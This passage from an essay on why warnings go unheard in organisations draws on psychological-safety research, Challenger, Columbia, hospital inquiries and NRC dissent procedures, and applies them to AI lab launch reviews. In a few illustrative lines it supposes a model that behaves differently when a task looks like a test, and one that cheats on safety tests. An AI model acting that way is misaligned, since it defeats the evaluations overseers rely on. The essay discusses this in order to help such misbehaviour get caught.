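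An employee can bring these beliefs from an earlier job, so a new manager who would welcome criticism may never hear any. The belief that criticism needs solid data is a particular problem for AI safety. An early sign that a model behaves differently when a task looks like a test may be three odd transcripts, and the person who found them has no solution to offer. If that person waits for solid data, the model may launch before they speak up.

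The reactions of leaders above the immediate manager also matter. Psych Safety's *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* summarises 89 interviews that Detert and Linda Treviño conducted in four units of a large technology firm. When employees explained why they did or didn't speak up, they mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their own boss. A safety team with a kind manager may still keep quiet because of what a vice-president once said in a meeting.

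### Psychological safety in hospitals and work teams

Edmondson came to the subject while studying drug errors in eight units of two hospitals in the 1990s. She expected better-run teams to make fewer errors, but her 1996 paper reported that units with more open nurse managers had higher rates of detected errors. The rates differed about tenfold between units. She attributed this to the better teams being more willing to talk about their mistakes, rather than making more of them. A second researcher, who didn't know the error rates, observed the units and ranked them by openness, and his ranking closely matched the rates.

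The study covered only eight units, a tiny sample, but it is still a good reason to distrust a low number of complaints. If one lab records 40 safety concerns in a year and another records two, the second may be safer, or it may have frightened its staff out of reporting them.

In 1999 Edmondson published a larger study of 51 teams at a company that made office furniture. She asked members how far they agreed with seven statements, such as that the team would hold a mistake against them. Teams with higher psychological safety did more to seek feedback and discuss errors, and outsiders who received or observed the teams' work rated the performance of those that did so more highly. By 2017 there were enough studies for *Psychological Safety* (Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues) to combine 136 independent samples, covering more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. Edmondson recounts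 in HR Magazine that Google, which owns DeepMind, studied its own teams for four years and concluded that psychological safety was the most important factor in the high-performing ones.

Rank strongly affects who feels safe. In 2006 Ingrid Nembhard and Edmondson published a survey of staff in 23 intensive care units for newborns. Doctors felt safest, followed by nurses and then respiratory therapists, who manage the babies' breathing equipment. The gap was smaller in units whose leaders invited and appreciated other people's contributions, a practice Nembhard and Edmondson call *leader inclusiveness*.

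A lab may need more than friendlier leaders. The same staff rated both their leaders and their own sense of safety, and people who are happy at work tend to rate everything higher, so the link between the two may be exaggerated. A more recent study in the same kind of unit, *Leader behaviors to improve teamwork during interprofessional rounds in the NICU*, found a much weaker link. Leaders' teamwork behaviour predicted both psychological safety and speaking up, but explained only about 4% of the variation in each. One study with about 115 responses doesn't settle the matter, but it suggests that how leaders behave on rounds can't make up for everything else staff know about their workplace.

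Derrick Bransby, Michaela Kerrissey and Edmondson also reported in 2024, from surveys of more than 10,000 healthcare workers, that new employees felt psychologically safer than their longer-serving colleagues but lost much of that feeling within about a year. If AI labs are similar, leaders of a fast-growing lab could mistake the candour of recent hires for a lasting part of its culture.

### Having the power to act

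Even people who feel safe may have little influence. In 2023 David Gray Widder and colleagues published a study of software engineers' ethical concerns, based on 115 survey responses and 21 interviews across five continents. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to doubts about whether the whole industry should exist, and included military uses, surveillance, privacy and advertising. Most of these engineers could see the problem but had trouble doing anything about it, because of their own precarious positions and their employers' incentives. Even engineers who were fairly powerful by ordinary standards had this trouble.

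The respondents volunteered, and few would have worked at today's leading AI labs, so the study doesn't establish how common the problem is there. It does show that *L* can include more than shares, since an engineer whose visa depends on the job could lose the right to stay in the country. Widder and colleagues conclude that companies and educators should put less effort into teaching engineers to recognise ethical issues and more into helping them gain the power, often collective, to resolve them.

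In one laboratory experiment and two surveys described by NYU Stern, Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan found that people withhold concerns partly because they feel they have little power compared with others at work. Huang, Wilkinson and Barry (2023) argue in *The role of contextual voice efficacy on employee voice and silence* that research on voice has split into separate literatures. Psychologists study leaders and team climate, while scholars of industrial relations study unions and collective bargaining, which can protect people whatever their manager is like. Employees who raise a concern together lower the risk to each of them and make the concern harder to ignore.

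### Routines that ask for objections

Detert has found that the more courage people think an act requires, the less often they do it, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Courage to Be Candid*. Aviation and medicine have therefore tried to make objecting routine, so that a junior person who objects is only following procedure.

In the simplest example, a briefing before a flight or an operation, the leader explains the plan and asks each person for concerns. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has the team introduce themselves by name and asks the surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurses to go through their critical concerns. When eight hospitals around the world adopted it, deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, as Alex Haynes and colleagues reported in 2009. But David Urbach and colleagues found in 2014 that when 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted surgical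 checklists, deaths fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could have been chance. One plausible explanation is that many Ontario teams ticked the boxes without having the conversation. The checklist also reminds staff to give antibiotics and count sponges, so neither result isolates the effect of speaking up.

Other routines set out what the critic should say or do. Under the *two-challenge rule*, which comes from aviation, a crew member who challenges the flying pilot twice without a proper answer takes over the controls. A nurse can't take over an operation, so in the medical version staff repeat an ignored concern and then go to someone more senior. Hospitals also teach staff phrases of increasing urgency: "I am concerned," "I am uncomfortable," "this is a safety issue."

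May Pian-Smith and colleagues tested the two-challenge rule in 2009 with 40 trainee anaesthetists. Each trainee worked through a simulated case in which senior staff made questionable decisions. An instructor then taught them the rule and how to challenge people by stating their own view and asking about the other person's. In a second case, the trainees challenged senior anaesthetists and surgeons more often and more effectively. The study had no control group, so the trainees may have done better because they had just practised or had guessed what the instructors wanted.

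In 2016, Daniel Raemer, Pian-Smith and colleagues published a stricter test. They randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthetists from Boston to take a 50-minute workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation that gave them three occasions to speak up. The 35 who had already taken the workshop did not speak up significantly more than the 36 who hadn't. A trial of this size could have missed a small benefit, but it would probably have detected a large one. When the researchers asked what had held people back, the most common answers included uncertainty about the problem, respect for the other person's experience and the repercussions they expected, and a workshop does little to change any of these.

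Encouragement from the person in charge may work better. In a 2014 experiment by Maria Barzallo Salazar and colleagues, 55 medical students assisted in a simulated operation during which the surgeon deliberately made a mistake. Of the 28 students the surgeon had encouraged to speak up, 23 (82%) spoke up about the mistake, compared with 8 of the 27 (30%) the surgeon had discouraged. Some of that difference comes from the discouragement, so it overstates what encouragement would add in a neutral workplace. The students also had no career at stake. Even so, a few remarks from the surgeon made more difference than the workshop did for experienced specialists.

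Reviews offer limited support for training people to speak up. Sara Kim and colleagues screened 9,627 studies for a 2020 review and found 14 that evaluated such training for health professionals. Most of the 14 tested a single session, usually in a simulation and with members of only one profession. Kim and colleagues found limited evidence about which parts of the training worked. In the same year, Róisín O'Donovan and Eilish McAuliffe reviewed attempts to improve psychological safety and speaking up and found mixed results.

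The speaking rule may explain why training alone does so little. Training makes an objection easier to put into words, and a clearer objection may be slightly more persuasive, which raises *p* a little. It doesn't change who writes the critic's performance review or what happened to the last person who objected. The two-challenge rule works in a cockpit because the second challenge gives the junior pilot authority, and the captain has learned the same rule and expects the challenge. If only the juniors take the course, they learn what to say, but their seniors haven't agreed to have that conversation.

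### What lab staff know and expect

In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the initiative's founder, Karl Koch, gave early results from its anonymous survey of staff at leading AI companies. He said that 55% of respondents didn't know that their company's whistleblowing policy existed or where to find it, even though the company claimed to have one. The vast majority had received no training in the policy. About half had little confidence in their own ability to judge risks, more than 90% couldn't name an organisation that supports whistleblowers, and none was confident that a government would understand a report or act on it.

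Koch quoted these percentages without a sample size, so we can't tell how precise they are. If 11 of 20 people didn't know about the policy, the true share could easily be anywhere from 34% to 74%, even in a random sample. If 110 of 200 didn't know, the range would be 48% to 62%. The respondents weren't a random sample, since AIWI sent the survey through its own network. People who answer a whistleblowing survey probably know more about reporting than their colleagues, so the 55% may be too low. They may also distrust their employers more, so they may overestimate the risk of retaliation.

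AIWI has published individual comments about trust, but no percentage. In comments on *AI Companies*, AIWI's campaign page asking labs to publish their policies, one respondent expected subtle, indirect consequences from using the official channels, and another person felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. A former insider told AIWI that managers automatically found out when an employee took internal whistleblowing training. If that is true of any lab, the training itself would frighten people. AIWI has since started a second survey with Coventry University, open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It includes questions about what stops people from speaking, and AIWI plans to publish a report on it.

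Companies could settle much of this by surveying their staff and publishing the answers. Outside assessors haven't pressed them hard on it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) asked AI companies sixteen questions about what their policies cover and how they work, but none about whether employees know or trust them.

Staff also judge *q* from what they see happen to other people. Nathan Labenz, an outside tester of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2022, thought the testing team was too small and the safety measures ineffective. By his account, OpenAI dismissed him from the programme because he took these concerns to its board. According to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Meta has a reasonable written whistleblowing policy but undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The Information reported that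 one unnamed AI company responded to AIWI's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, and employees who hear of such a letter will probably learn more from it than from a written policy.

They have much less information for estimating *p*. When AIWI began its campaign, no major AI company published how many concerns it had received or what had resulted from them, and Koch wasn't aware of any that shared this even with its own staff. Yet in a 2024 study that AIWI cites, slightly more than half of 70 Dutch companies published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Publishing such figures would be an easy way to counter the belief that speaking up is futile, provided that the company had acted on some of the concerns.

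### Shares, chat and launch reviews

The $5 million in the worked example is invented, but a long-serving researcher at a successful lab could well hold that much in shares, and people who leave usually lose any shares that haven't vested. Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep even their vested shares. A researcher who is already rich can afford to lose the job. The prospect of losing shares may affect mid-career staff most, since they have a lot of unvested shares and little reputation to protect them.

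Open internal chat can help insiders speak up. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, wrote that practically everything there ran on Slack, a workplace messaging service. In a large open channel, an employee can discover within minutes that nine colleagues share a worry, which makes it less likely that each will wait for the others. But a message to hundreds of people leaves a permanent record and can embarrass a boss in public, which Detert and Edmondson's interviewees thought they must never do. The company also decides how open chat can be. French-Owen described OpenAI as very secretive, and Labenz recalls Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that its culture is open but that it shares key information only with those who need to know. Such secrecy protects valuable research but makes it harder for staff to check a suspicion with a colleague before they risk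 raising it.

How much people speak up is nearly independent of how much they hold back, so a busy chat channel is weak evidence that people are saying what matters most. Managers have to ask, and the launch review is an obvious place to do it, since it brings together people who know the model shortly before the company decides whether to release it. Asking "Any objections?" at the end of the meeting, after an executive has announced the release date, discourages people from raising any. Instead, every reviewer could write down their most serious remaining worry before the meeting, and the group could discuss the answers before the chair gives an opinion. Nobody would then have to volunteer, and a junior evaluator with three odd transcripts would have a reason to mention them.

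Outsiders can seldom tell whether a lab's launch reviews work like this, but independent reviewers who interview staff could find out. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which employees told outside auditors about problems they had kept from senior management. It also warns that staff may censor themselves in front of a reviewer. This seems especially likely if the company chooses who gets interviewed or can work out from the final report who said what.

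## Why warnings that are spoken go unheeded

In several of the best-documented disasters, staff described the danger in time to people who could have prevented it, and those people went ahead anyway. Researchers who study troubled software projects call an organisation's failure to act on a clear warning the *deaf effect*. Aled Jones and Daniel Kelly applied the idea to health care in *Deafening silence?* (2014). They pointed out that inquiries into British care scandals repeatedly found that staff had raised the alarm, so urging employees to speak up more would have missed much of the problem.

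### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Its booster rockets were built in segments, and rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. One of those joints leaked. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had warned that cold weather might stop the rings from sealing. The presidential commission on the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, took testimony from nearly everyone involved.

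On the afternoon of 27 January, the engineers in Utah learned that the launch site in Florida would be far below freezing overnight. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, asked them to prepare a recommendation and said that engineers, not programme managers, should make the decision. At 8.45 that evening they presented their charts by telephone to NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, and to NASA officials in Florida.

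Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, explained that cold rubber is stiff and slow to fill a gap, so sealing the joint would be like pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. On the coldest previous launch, with the rings at 53°F (12°C), far more soot had blown past the first ring than on a later, warmer flight. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, therefore recommended against launching below 53°F, which was above the 26°F forecast for launch time.

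George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled but wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice. Somebody pointed out that soot had also escaped on a launch at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the cold launch had been much worse, but when NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he couldn't. He had been trying to get the data since October. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the old ones. He said the new rule might keep NASA from flying until April.

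Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through the sketches and photographs again and gave up when they realised they weren't getting through. According to Boisjoly, nobody in the room spoke in favour of launching. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager there, then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers, including Lund, made the final decision without the other engineers. At about eleven o'clock Thiokol told NASA that the evidence was inconclusive and that it now recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz, a NASA manager, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody on the line answered.

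Lund later tried to explain his change of mind by saying that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall it was ready to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that he could never have proved that the seals would fail, because five of them held even on Challenger's last flight. If NASA had required proof that the launch was safe, the engineers' evidence would have been enough to stop it, since the rings would be 27 degrees colder than on any earlier flight.

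Managers then failed to pass the warning on to the top launch officials. Reinartz chose not to tell his superior, Arnold Aldrich. Mulloy spoke to Aldrich late that night about the weather at sea, where ships were waiting to recover the boosters, but didn't mention the two-hour argument about the seals. At five in the morning Mulloy and Reinartz told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern and that they had resolved it. Lucas told nobody else because, as the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reported, he thought the "reporting chain" didn't require it. Aldrich, the launch director and two other top officials all testified that they never knew of Thiokol's objection. General Donald Kutyna, another member of the Commission, said that if he had just argued with Boeing for two hours about whether a wing would fall off, he would at least mention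 it to the pilot.

Each person in this chain passed on the conclusion without the disagreement behind it. Executives at an AI lab can miss a warning in the same way if their summary of a launch review records only that the safety team "raised and resolved" a concern. They would also need to know who still disagreed and what had persuaded the others.

### How damage came to look normal

The Presidential Commission blamed poor communication and found that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves to accommodate a major customer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the documents and gave a less comfortable explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that people had mostly followed the rules, although she had expected to find managers breaking them under pressure.

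The designers had never meant hot gas to reach the O-rings. When boosters came back from early flights with scorched rings, engineers investigated, found reasons to think the damage would stay within limits, and cleared the next flight. Every safe return made the damage look more ordinary. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. People who repeatedly accept a departure from the design without suffering for it come to treat it as the standard. In its chapter on the history of the joint, the Presidential Commission describes a similar process. NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally accepted it as a risk of flying.

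Paperwork helped hide the decline. In July 1985, after a flight on which a primary ring had failed and the backup ring had eroded, NASA formally barred further launches unless someone waived the restriction. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row, and the senior officials responsible for the launch knew of neither the restriction nor the waivers. Because the booster project didn't classify erosion as an anomaly, it filed no anomaly reports that might have alerted them. The night before the launch, Thiokol's managers took comfort from tests in which a ring had sealed with far more material missing than had burned away on any flight. Feynman rejected this reasoning in his appendix to the Commission's report, writing that "erosion was a clue that something was wrong."

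Vaughan's account makes it harder to divide the participants into brave engineers and reckless managers, since Thiokol's engineers had helped to clear the earlier flights. On her account, the problem is also harder to cure, because replacing a few managers wouldn't have removed the habit. An AI lab could drift in the same way. If a model cheats on 2% of its safety tests and its release goes well, the next review may accept 3% as "similar to the previous model", even though nobody decided that models should cheat.

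Schedule pressure only partly explains the decision to launch. NASA had postponed the launch by a day on 27 January because of crosswinds, so its managers were willing to stop when the weather broke a written limit. The temperature of the joints had no written limit, so Boisjoly had to argue in a single evening both for setting one and for applying it. This should worry AI labs, because their safety frameworks list the dangers that their writers had thought of, and somebody who finds a danger that isn't on the list is in the same position as Boisjoly.

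### Columbia and the missing photographs

Seventeen years later, NASA lost a second shuttle. A piece of insulating foam struck Columbia's left wing about 82 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003. The damage let hot gas into the wing during re-entry on 1 February, and all seven crew members died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board published its report that August.

The engineers assessing the strike couldn't judge the damage from film of the launch, so they wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The Board traced three requests for pictures, made through different channels, and managers turned down or dropped all of them. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked around for anyone with a "requirement" for the pictures, but she didn't ask the assessment team. She found nobody and ended the inquiries that a colleague had begun with the Defense Department.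 The assessment team's members understood that they had to show a mandatory need, which they could hardly do without seeing the wing. The Board wrote that they were "having to prove that the situation was unsafe", as Thiokol's engineers had.

Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the team, drafted an e-mail that called the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and reminded his readers of NASA's own posters telling staff to say so if something wasn't safe. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it to the managers, because he didn't want to jump the chain of command. He later told ABC News that he was too low in the organisation to challenge Ham. His case is partly one of silence, and it fits the unspoken rule against going over the boss's head that Detert and Edmondson found. But he had already asked for the pictures through his own chain of command, and he fell silent after the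 refusal, as people who expect to be ignored tend to do.

Foam had come off the tank on more than 80% of the 79 missions for which the Board had usable pictures, and managers had come to see it mainly as a maintenance problem. They also had a deadline, because NASA had promised to complete a major stage of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004. NASA had sent them a screensaver that counted down to the date.

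Ham's decision is harder to defend than Mulloy's because Boisjoly wanted NASA to stop a launch on evidence he admitted was incomplete, while Columbia's engineers only wanted a way to find out whether the shuttle was damaged. NASA later judged that the shuttle Atlantis might have been able to rescue the crew, though at great risk, if managers had learned of the damage early enough. After the accident, NASA wrote a formal procedure for dissent and gave engineers a technical authority independent of the programme managers.

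### Hospitals that had the warnings

Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist, joined the Bristol Royal Infirmary in 1988 and soon thought that too many babies were dying after heart surgery there. He wrote to the chief executive in 1990 and then collected figures with a colleague. The chief executive regarded clinical standards as a matter for the clinicians, which was a poor safeguard because one of the two surgeons concerned later also became the hospital's medical director. In January 1995, doctors met on the evening before an operation on an eighteen-month-old boy, Joshua Loveday. Bolsin argued against operating, but the others decided to proceed, and the boy died. Ian Kennedy's public inquiry concluded in 2001 that, after open-heart surgery between 1991 and 1995, some 30 to 35 more children under one had died at Bristol than in a typical unit.

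Helene Donnelly, an emergency nurse at Stafford Hospital, filed around a hundred reports in the 2000s about poor care and about senior nurses who had told staff to falsify waiting times. Colleagues threatened her. The Mid Staffordshire trust, which ran the hospital, was cutting costs and trying to win more independence from the government. Robert Francis, who led the public inquiry, wrote in 2013 that the trust's culture focused on "doing the system's business – not that of the patients". Unlike Thiokol's engineers, who had one evening, Donnelly had years and an official form for reporting her concerns, so her case shows that a channel for complaints isn't enough.

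*Why do systems for responding to concerns and complaints so often fail patients, families and healthcare staff?* (Graham Martin, Sarah Chew and Mary Dixon-Woods, 2021) draws on interviews in the English health service. It argues that formal systems sort concerns into categories, each with its own procedure and standard of evidence. A concern about a pattern of small events, or about how people treat one another, loses much of its meaning when translated into those terms. The handler may follow the procedure correctly and close the case without anyone addressing what the person was worried about. Most English hospitals now have guardians who help staff raise concerns, but a guardian can't make the hospital's managers act.

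The most recent British inquiry dealt with doctors who suspected a colleague of murder. Juries convicted Lucy Letby, a nurse at the Countess of Chester Hospital, of murdering seven babies and trying to murder others in 2015 and 2016. Hits Radio's *Lucy Letby* reports that she maintains her innocence and that her lawyers have taken her case to the body that reviews possible miscarriages of justice. Lady Justice Thirlwall's report on the hospital, published on 15 September 2026, didn't examine whether the convictions were right. It found "a complete failure" to protect the babies despite the doctors' repeated concerns (Pilling, Barlow and Payne, 2026, *‘Complete failure’ to protect babies from killer nurse Lucy Letby, inquiry finds*).

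The Department of Health and Social Care's *Government response to the Thirlwall Inquiry* (2026) recounts that the doctors raised the possibility of deliberate harm early, but the hospital repeatedly failed to go to the police. According to Patient Safety Learning, Letby won a grievance, and the chief executive, Tony Chambers, asked the consultants to attend mediation with her. The BBC (2024) reported that Chambers told the inquiry he had never discouraged a police investigation and that executives had been unable to find evidence of a crime. His answer helps to explain the failure, because the executives were looking for proof before they called the police, whose job is to find it. Ham (2026), in *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report*, adds that all three executives at the centre of events were unwilling to take the consultants' concerns seriously, and criticises Thirlwall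 for neglecting the role of the hospital's board.

The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Recommendations* would shift the burden of proof from the person raising a concern to the manager who receives it. They call for a one-page protocol under which managers must act immediately on any suspicion of deliberate harm raised in good faith, even if the manager does not believe it or the person raising it is unsure. A manager may do nothing only if the concern is obviously irrational or malicious, and must record that judgement. The first action will probably be to move the suspected person away from patients while others investigate.

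This is a good rule when the protective step is easy to take and reverse and the danger is that a child will die, though some of the people it removes from their jobs will be innocent. An AI lab couldn't halt a release on every sincere suspicion, but it could apply the same rule to less disruptive steps, such as restricting a model's internet access for a few days while someone investigates the concern.

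### How managers judge their critics

Studies of ordinary workplaces provide some evidence of how managers regard critics when they aren't under the great pressure they faced in disasters. Ethan Burris, in *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012), distinguished *challenging voice*, which questions how the organisation does things, from *supportive voice*, which backs existing practice. In one field study and two experiments, managers saw employees who challenged them as less loyal and more threatening, rated their performance lower, and were less willing to endorse their ideas.

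The field study's result could also arise because weaker employees complain more. The experiments are better evidence that the challenge itself lowers the rating, although judging a fictional or temporary colleague isn't the same as managing someone for years. If the effect holds in AI labs, a safety researcher who objects to three launches in a row can expect a worse performance review, even from a manager who never intends to retaliate. A rule against retaliation would be hard to apply to such a review, because the manager believes it is accurate.

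In *Managing to Stay in the Dark* (2014), Nathanael Fast, Burris and Caroline Bartel studied which managers react worst to employees who speak up. At a multinational oil and gas company, managers who doubted their own competence asked for less input, and their employees spoke up less. In an experiment, people made to feel less capable as managers were less interested in hearing from employees and gave harsher judgments of one who spoke up. The researchers traced this to defensiveness, because criticism hurts more when a manager already fears being inadequate. A fast-growing AI lab may promote many researchers who have never managed anyone, and training and reassuring them might help its internal critics more than another reporting channel would. This is an inference from an oil company and an experiment, and nobody has tested it in an AI lab.

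### Do the warnings only look clear afterwards?

Investigators studied all of these accidents and scandals because people died. Knowing the outcome of a decision changes how people judge it. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski showed this in 1995 by asking people about a city that could pay for a precaution against flooding. Given the same information about the risk, 24% of those who judged the decision in advance thought the city should pay, while 57% of those who learned that a flood had happened thought the city had been negligent not to.

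The choice of cases is a further problem, because a public inquiry usually follows only when managers ignored a warning that was right. Inquiries therefore leave out false alarms, such as a launch that went perfectly after an engineer predicted disaster. They also leave out correct warnings that were heeded, such as when a surgeon listens to a nurse and cancels an operation. As a result, they can't show how often organisations ignore warnings or how often a firm warning is correct.

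There is no good count of equally firm warnings that proved wrong, because few organisations record them. In one example from the AI industry, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 for fear of misuse, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of any. The nine-month delay did little obvious damage.

The shuttle data allow a partial answer for one warning. On the night before the launch, the participants compared only flights on which the O-rings had suffered damage, and those flights showed no clear link with temperature. The Presidential Commission later added the undamaged flights. The rings had suffered on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

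(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.003

or about one in 300. Both sides had the necessary data that evening, and neither put it in this form. Boisjoly was right about the temperature, but NASA's complaint that his data "didn't hold together", as the Los Angeles Times quoted it, was a reasonable response to the charts he had. A colleague with an hour and some training in statistics could have made his warning much stronger.

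Even the stronger warning wouldn't have shown that disaster was certain. In 1989 Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used data from the earlier flights to estimate that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, compared with roughly 2% at 60°F. The 13% figure is uncertain because 31°F is 22 degrees colder than the coldest earlier flight. Taken at face value, it implies that Challenger would probably have returned safely. If it had, Boisjoly would have looked like an alarmist, even though his advice would have been just as good.

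An invented example shows how a lab should treat such odds. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 releases would cause serious harm, and insiders object firmly to 8 of those 10 and to 99 of the 990 safe ones. Managers hear 107 objections, of which 8 are right. An executive who has seen dozens of objections prove wrong will be tempted to ignore the next one. Yet a release that insiders object to has a 7.5% chance of causing harm, compared with 0.2% for one they don't. If the harm would cost $1 billion and a thorough check costs $20 million, the lab should check whenever insiders object, because the check prevents an expected loss of $75 million (assuming it always finds the problem). If the only possible response were a delay costing $200 million, the lab should usually go ahead with the release.

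When a lab decides whether to look into a warning, the critic's confidence matters less than the size of the possible harm and the effort needed to check. Columbia's engineers should have received the photographs they asked for, even if most such photographs would have shown an undamaged wing. A demand to cancel a release needs better evidence than a request for another week of testing, and a lab that treats both as attempts to block the launch will reject many requests it should grant. Labs could also record every firm objection and what happened later. After a few years they would know how often their critics were right, instead of relying on the cases people happen to remember.

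Hindsight doesn't excuse every failure in these cases. It can't explain why the officials who approved Challenger's launch never heard about the argument. Similarly, Thirlwall said at the end of her hearings, according to Patient Safety Learning, that she would report a total failure of safeguarding whatever became of Letby's convictions. The hospital had to act on a serious suspicion whether or not it proved correct.

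### Who has to prove what before a release

AI labs have sometimes put the burden of proof on themselves. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections because it couldn't rule out that the model could give dangerous help to someone building a biological or chemical weapon, though it hadn't established that the model could. Two months later, OpenAI made a similar choice about biological risks with ChatGPT agent, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. Thiokol's engineers wanted NASA to reason like this about the cold. But both AI companies faced a danger their frameworks already covered, and both released the model with safeguards, so neither had to give up the launch.

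Critics carry more of the burden of proof when their concern falls outside the framework or threatens the launch date. The OpenAI employees who warned that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models were reportedly told that testing had to continue as fast as possible. Pranshu Verma, Nitasha Tiku and Cat Zakrzewski reported in The Washington Post in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week and had invited staff to the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Once executives have announced a date, anyone who wants more time has to justify the change, regardless of the framework's rules on the burden of proof.

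Tom Cunningham, an economist on OpenAI's economic research team, left in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. WIRED broke the story, and eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarises it. WIRED's unnamed sources said that at least one other member of the team had left. They also said that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on harms such as job losses, while promoting favourable results. One recent OpenAI report claimed that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

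After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal message that the company shouldn't avoid hard subjects but that, because it releases AI as well as studying it, people expect it to "take agency for the outcomes". A spokesman denied that OpenAI suppresses research and said that it had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that in October 2024 OpenAI disbanded the policy team that included its economic researchers and moved them under Chatterji. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, was leaving, and said that it had become hard for him to publish on all the topics that mattered to him.

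Kwon gave a reason in the message, which is more than many critics get. But that reason could equally justify delaying a study, softening its conclusion, or publishing an unwelcome result with a plan to deal with it. The public accounts don't identify any study that OpenAI blocked, so outsiders can't tell whether it rejected good research or weak papers with gloomy conclusions. They can't tell from a growing research budget either, because a company can publish more studies and still be selective about which ones it publishes.

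Comparing the evidence OpenAI demands for bad news with what it demands for good news would settle the dispute. If reviewers approve a favourable survey in a week but ask for three more analyses of a paper on job losses, the company is holding its researchers to a standard it doesn't apply to itself. OpenAI could answer the charge by registering each study before the results are known and later publishing either the findings or its reason for withholding them.

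## Written dissent procedures and the duty to answer

Jason Kwon chose to answer the complaint about OpenAI's economic research, whereas a formal dissent procedure requires a written answer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has used such procedures for decades. An early draft, the NRC's *Proposed policy and procedures for differing professional opinions*, committed the agency to judging each opinion on its merits and pursuing it to a resolution.

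NRC staff now have two procedures for written dissent. *Non-concurrence* is an objection to a draft document before a manager signs it, and a *Differing Professional Opinion* (DPO) is an objection to a position the agency has already adopted. The table compares the rules in the two directives, NRC (2020) for non-concurrence and NRC (2023) for DPOs. The agency shortened its deadlines in March 2026.

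| | Non-concurrence | Differing Professional Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Who may file | Employees who wrote, contributed to, review or sign off on the draft; others if a manager agrees; no contractors | Almost any employee or contractor |
| Who reviews it | A coordinator picked by a senior manager | Normally a panel of three, including someone from the critic's list if there is one |
| Who decides | Normally the senior manager above the person signing the document | Normally the head of the office that issued the disputed position |
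| Deadline | The document's own, which managers should extend if necessary | A goal of 135 business days |
| Appeal | None against the outcome, but the critic can file a DPO later | Employees only, within 15 business days |
| Publication | Management decides | Management decides, if the critic asks for release |
| The decision meanwhile | Normally waits | Stands |

### How the nuclear procedures work

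An employee who wants to non-concur must first discuss the problem informally, unless something prevents it. The employee then fills in a form with the reasons, the likely effect on the agency's work and a proposed alternative. The supervisor adds comments, and the coordinator agrees on a summary of the issues with the employee and writes an evaluation. The form then goes back to everyone who has to approve the document, and anyone who has already approved it can change their mind.

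Sending the form round again matters most. Before Challenger's launch, managers passed on the conclusion without the argument. Under the NRC directive, the objection stays with the document, even when it goes to the five commissioners who run the agency. A staff paper to the commissioners on changes to reactor inspections, for example, recorded that a colleague had non-concurred on part of it.

However, critics get a written evaluation only if they tick a box asking for one. The person who decides is also usually the boss of the manager whose document is in dispute, so the critic may be asking that person to overrule a subordinate.

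DPO panels are more independent. The chair should normally come from a different office and can't be the critic's supervisor or that supervisor's boss. As far as possible, nobody on the panel should have helped form the disputed position. The panel also has to ignore the critic's qualifications and possible motives, a stronger rule than most of the ancient tests of frank speakers.

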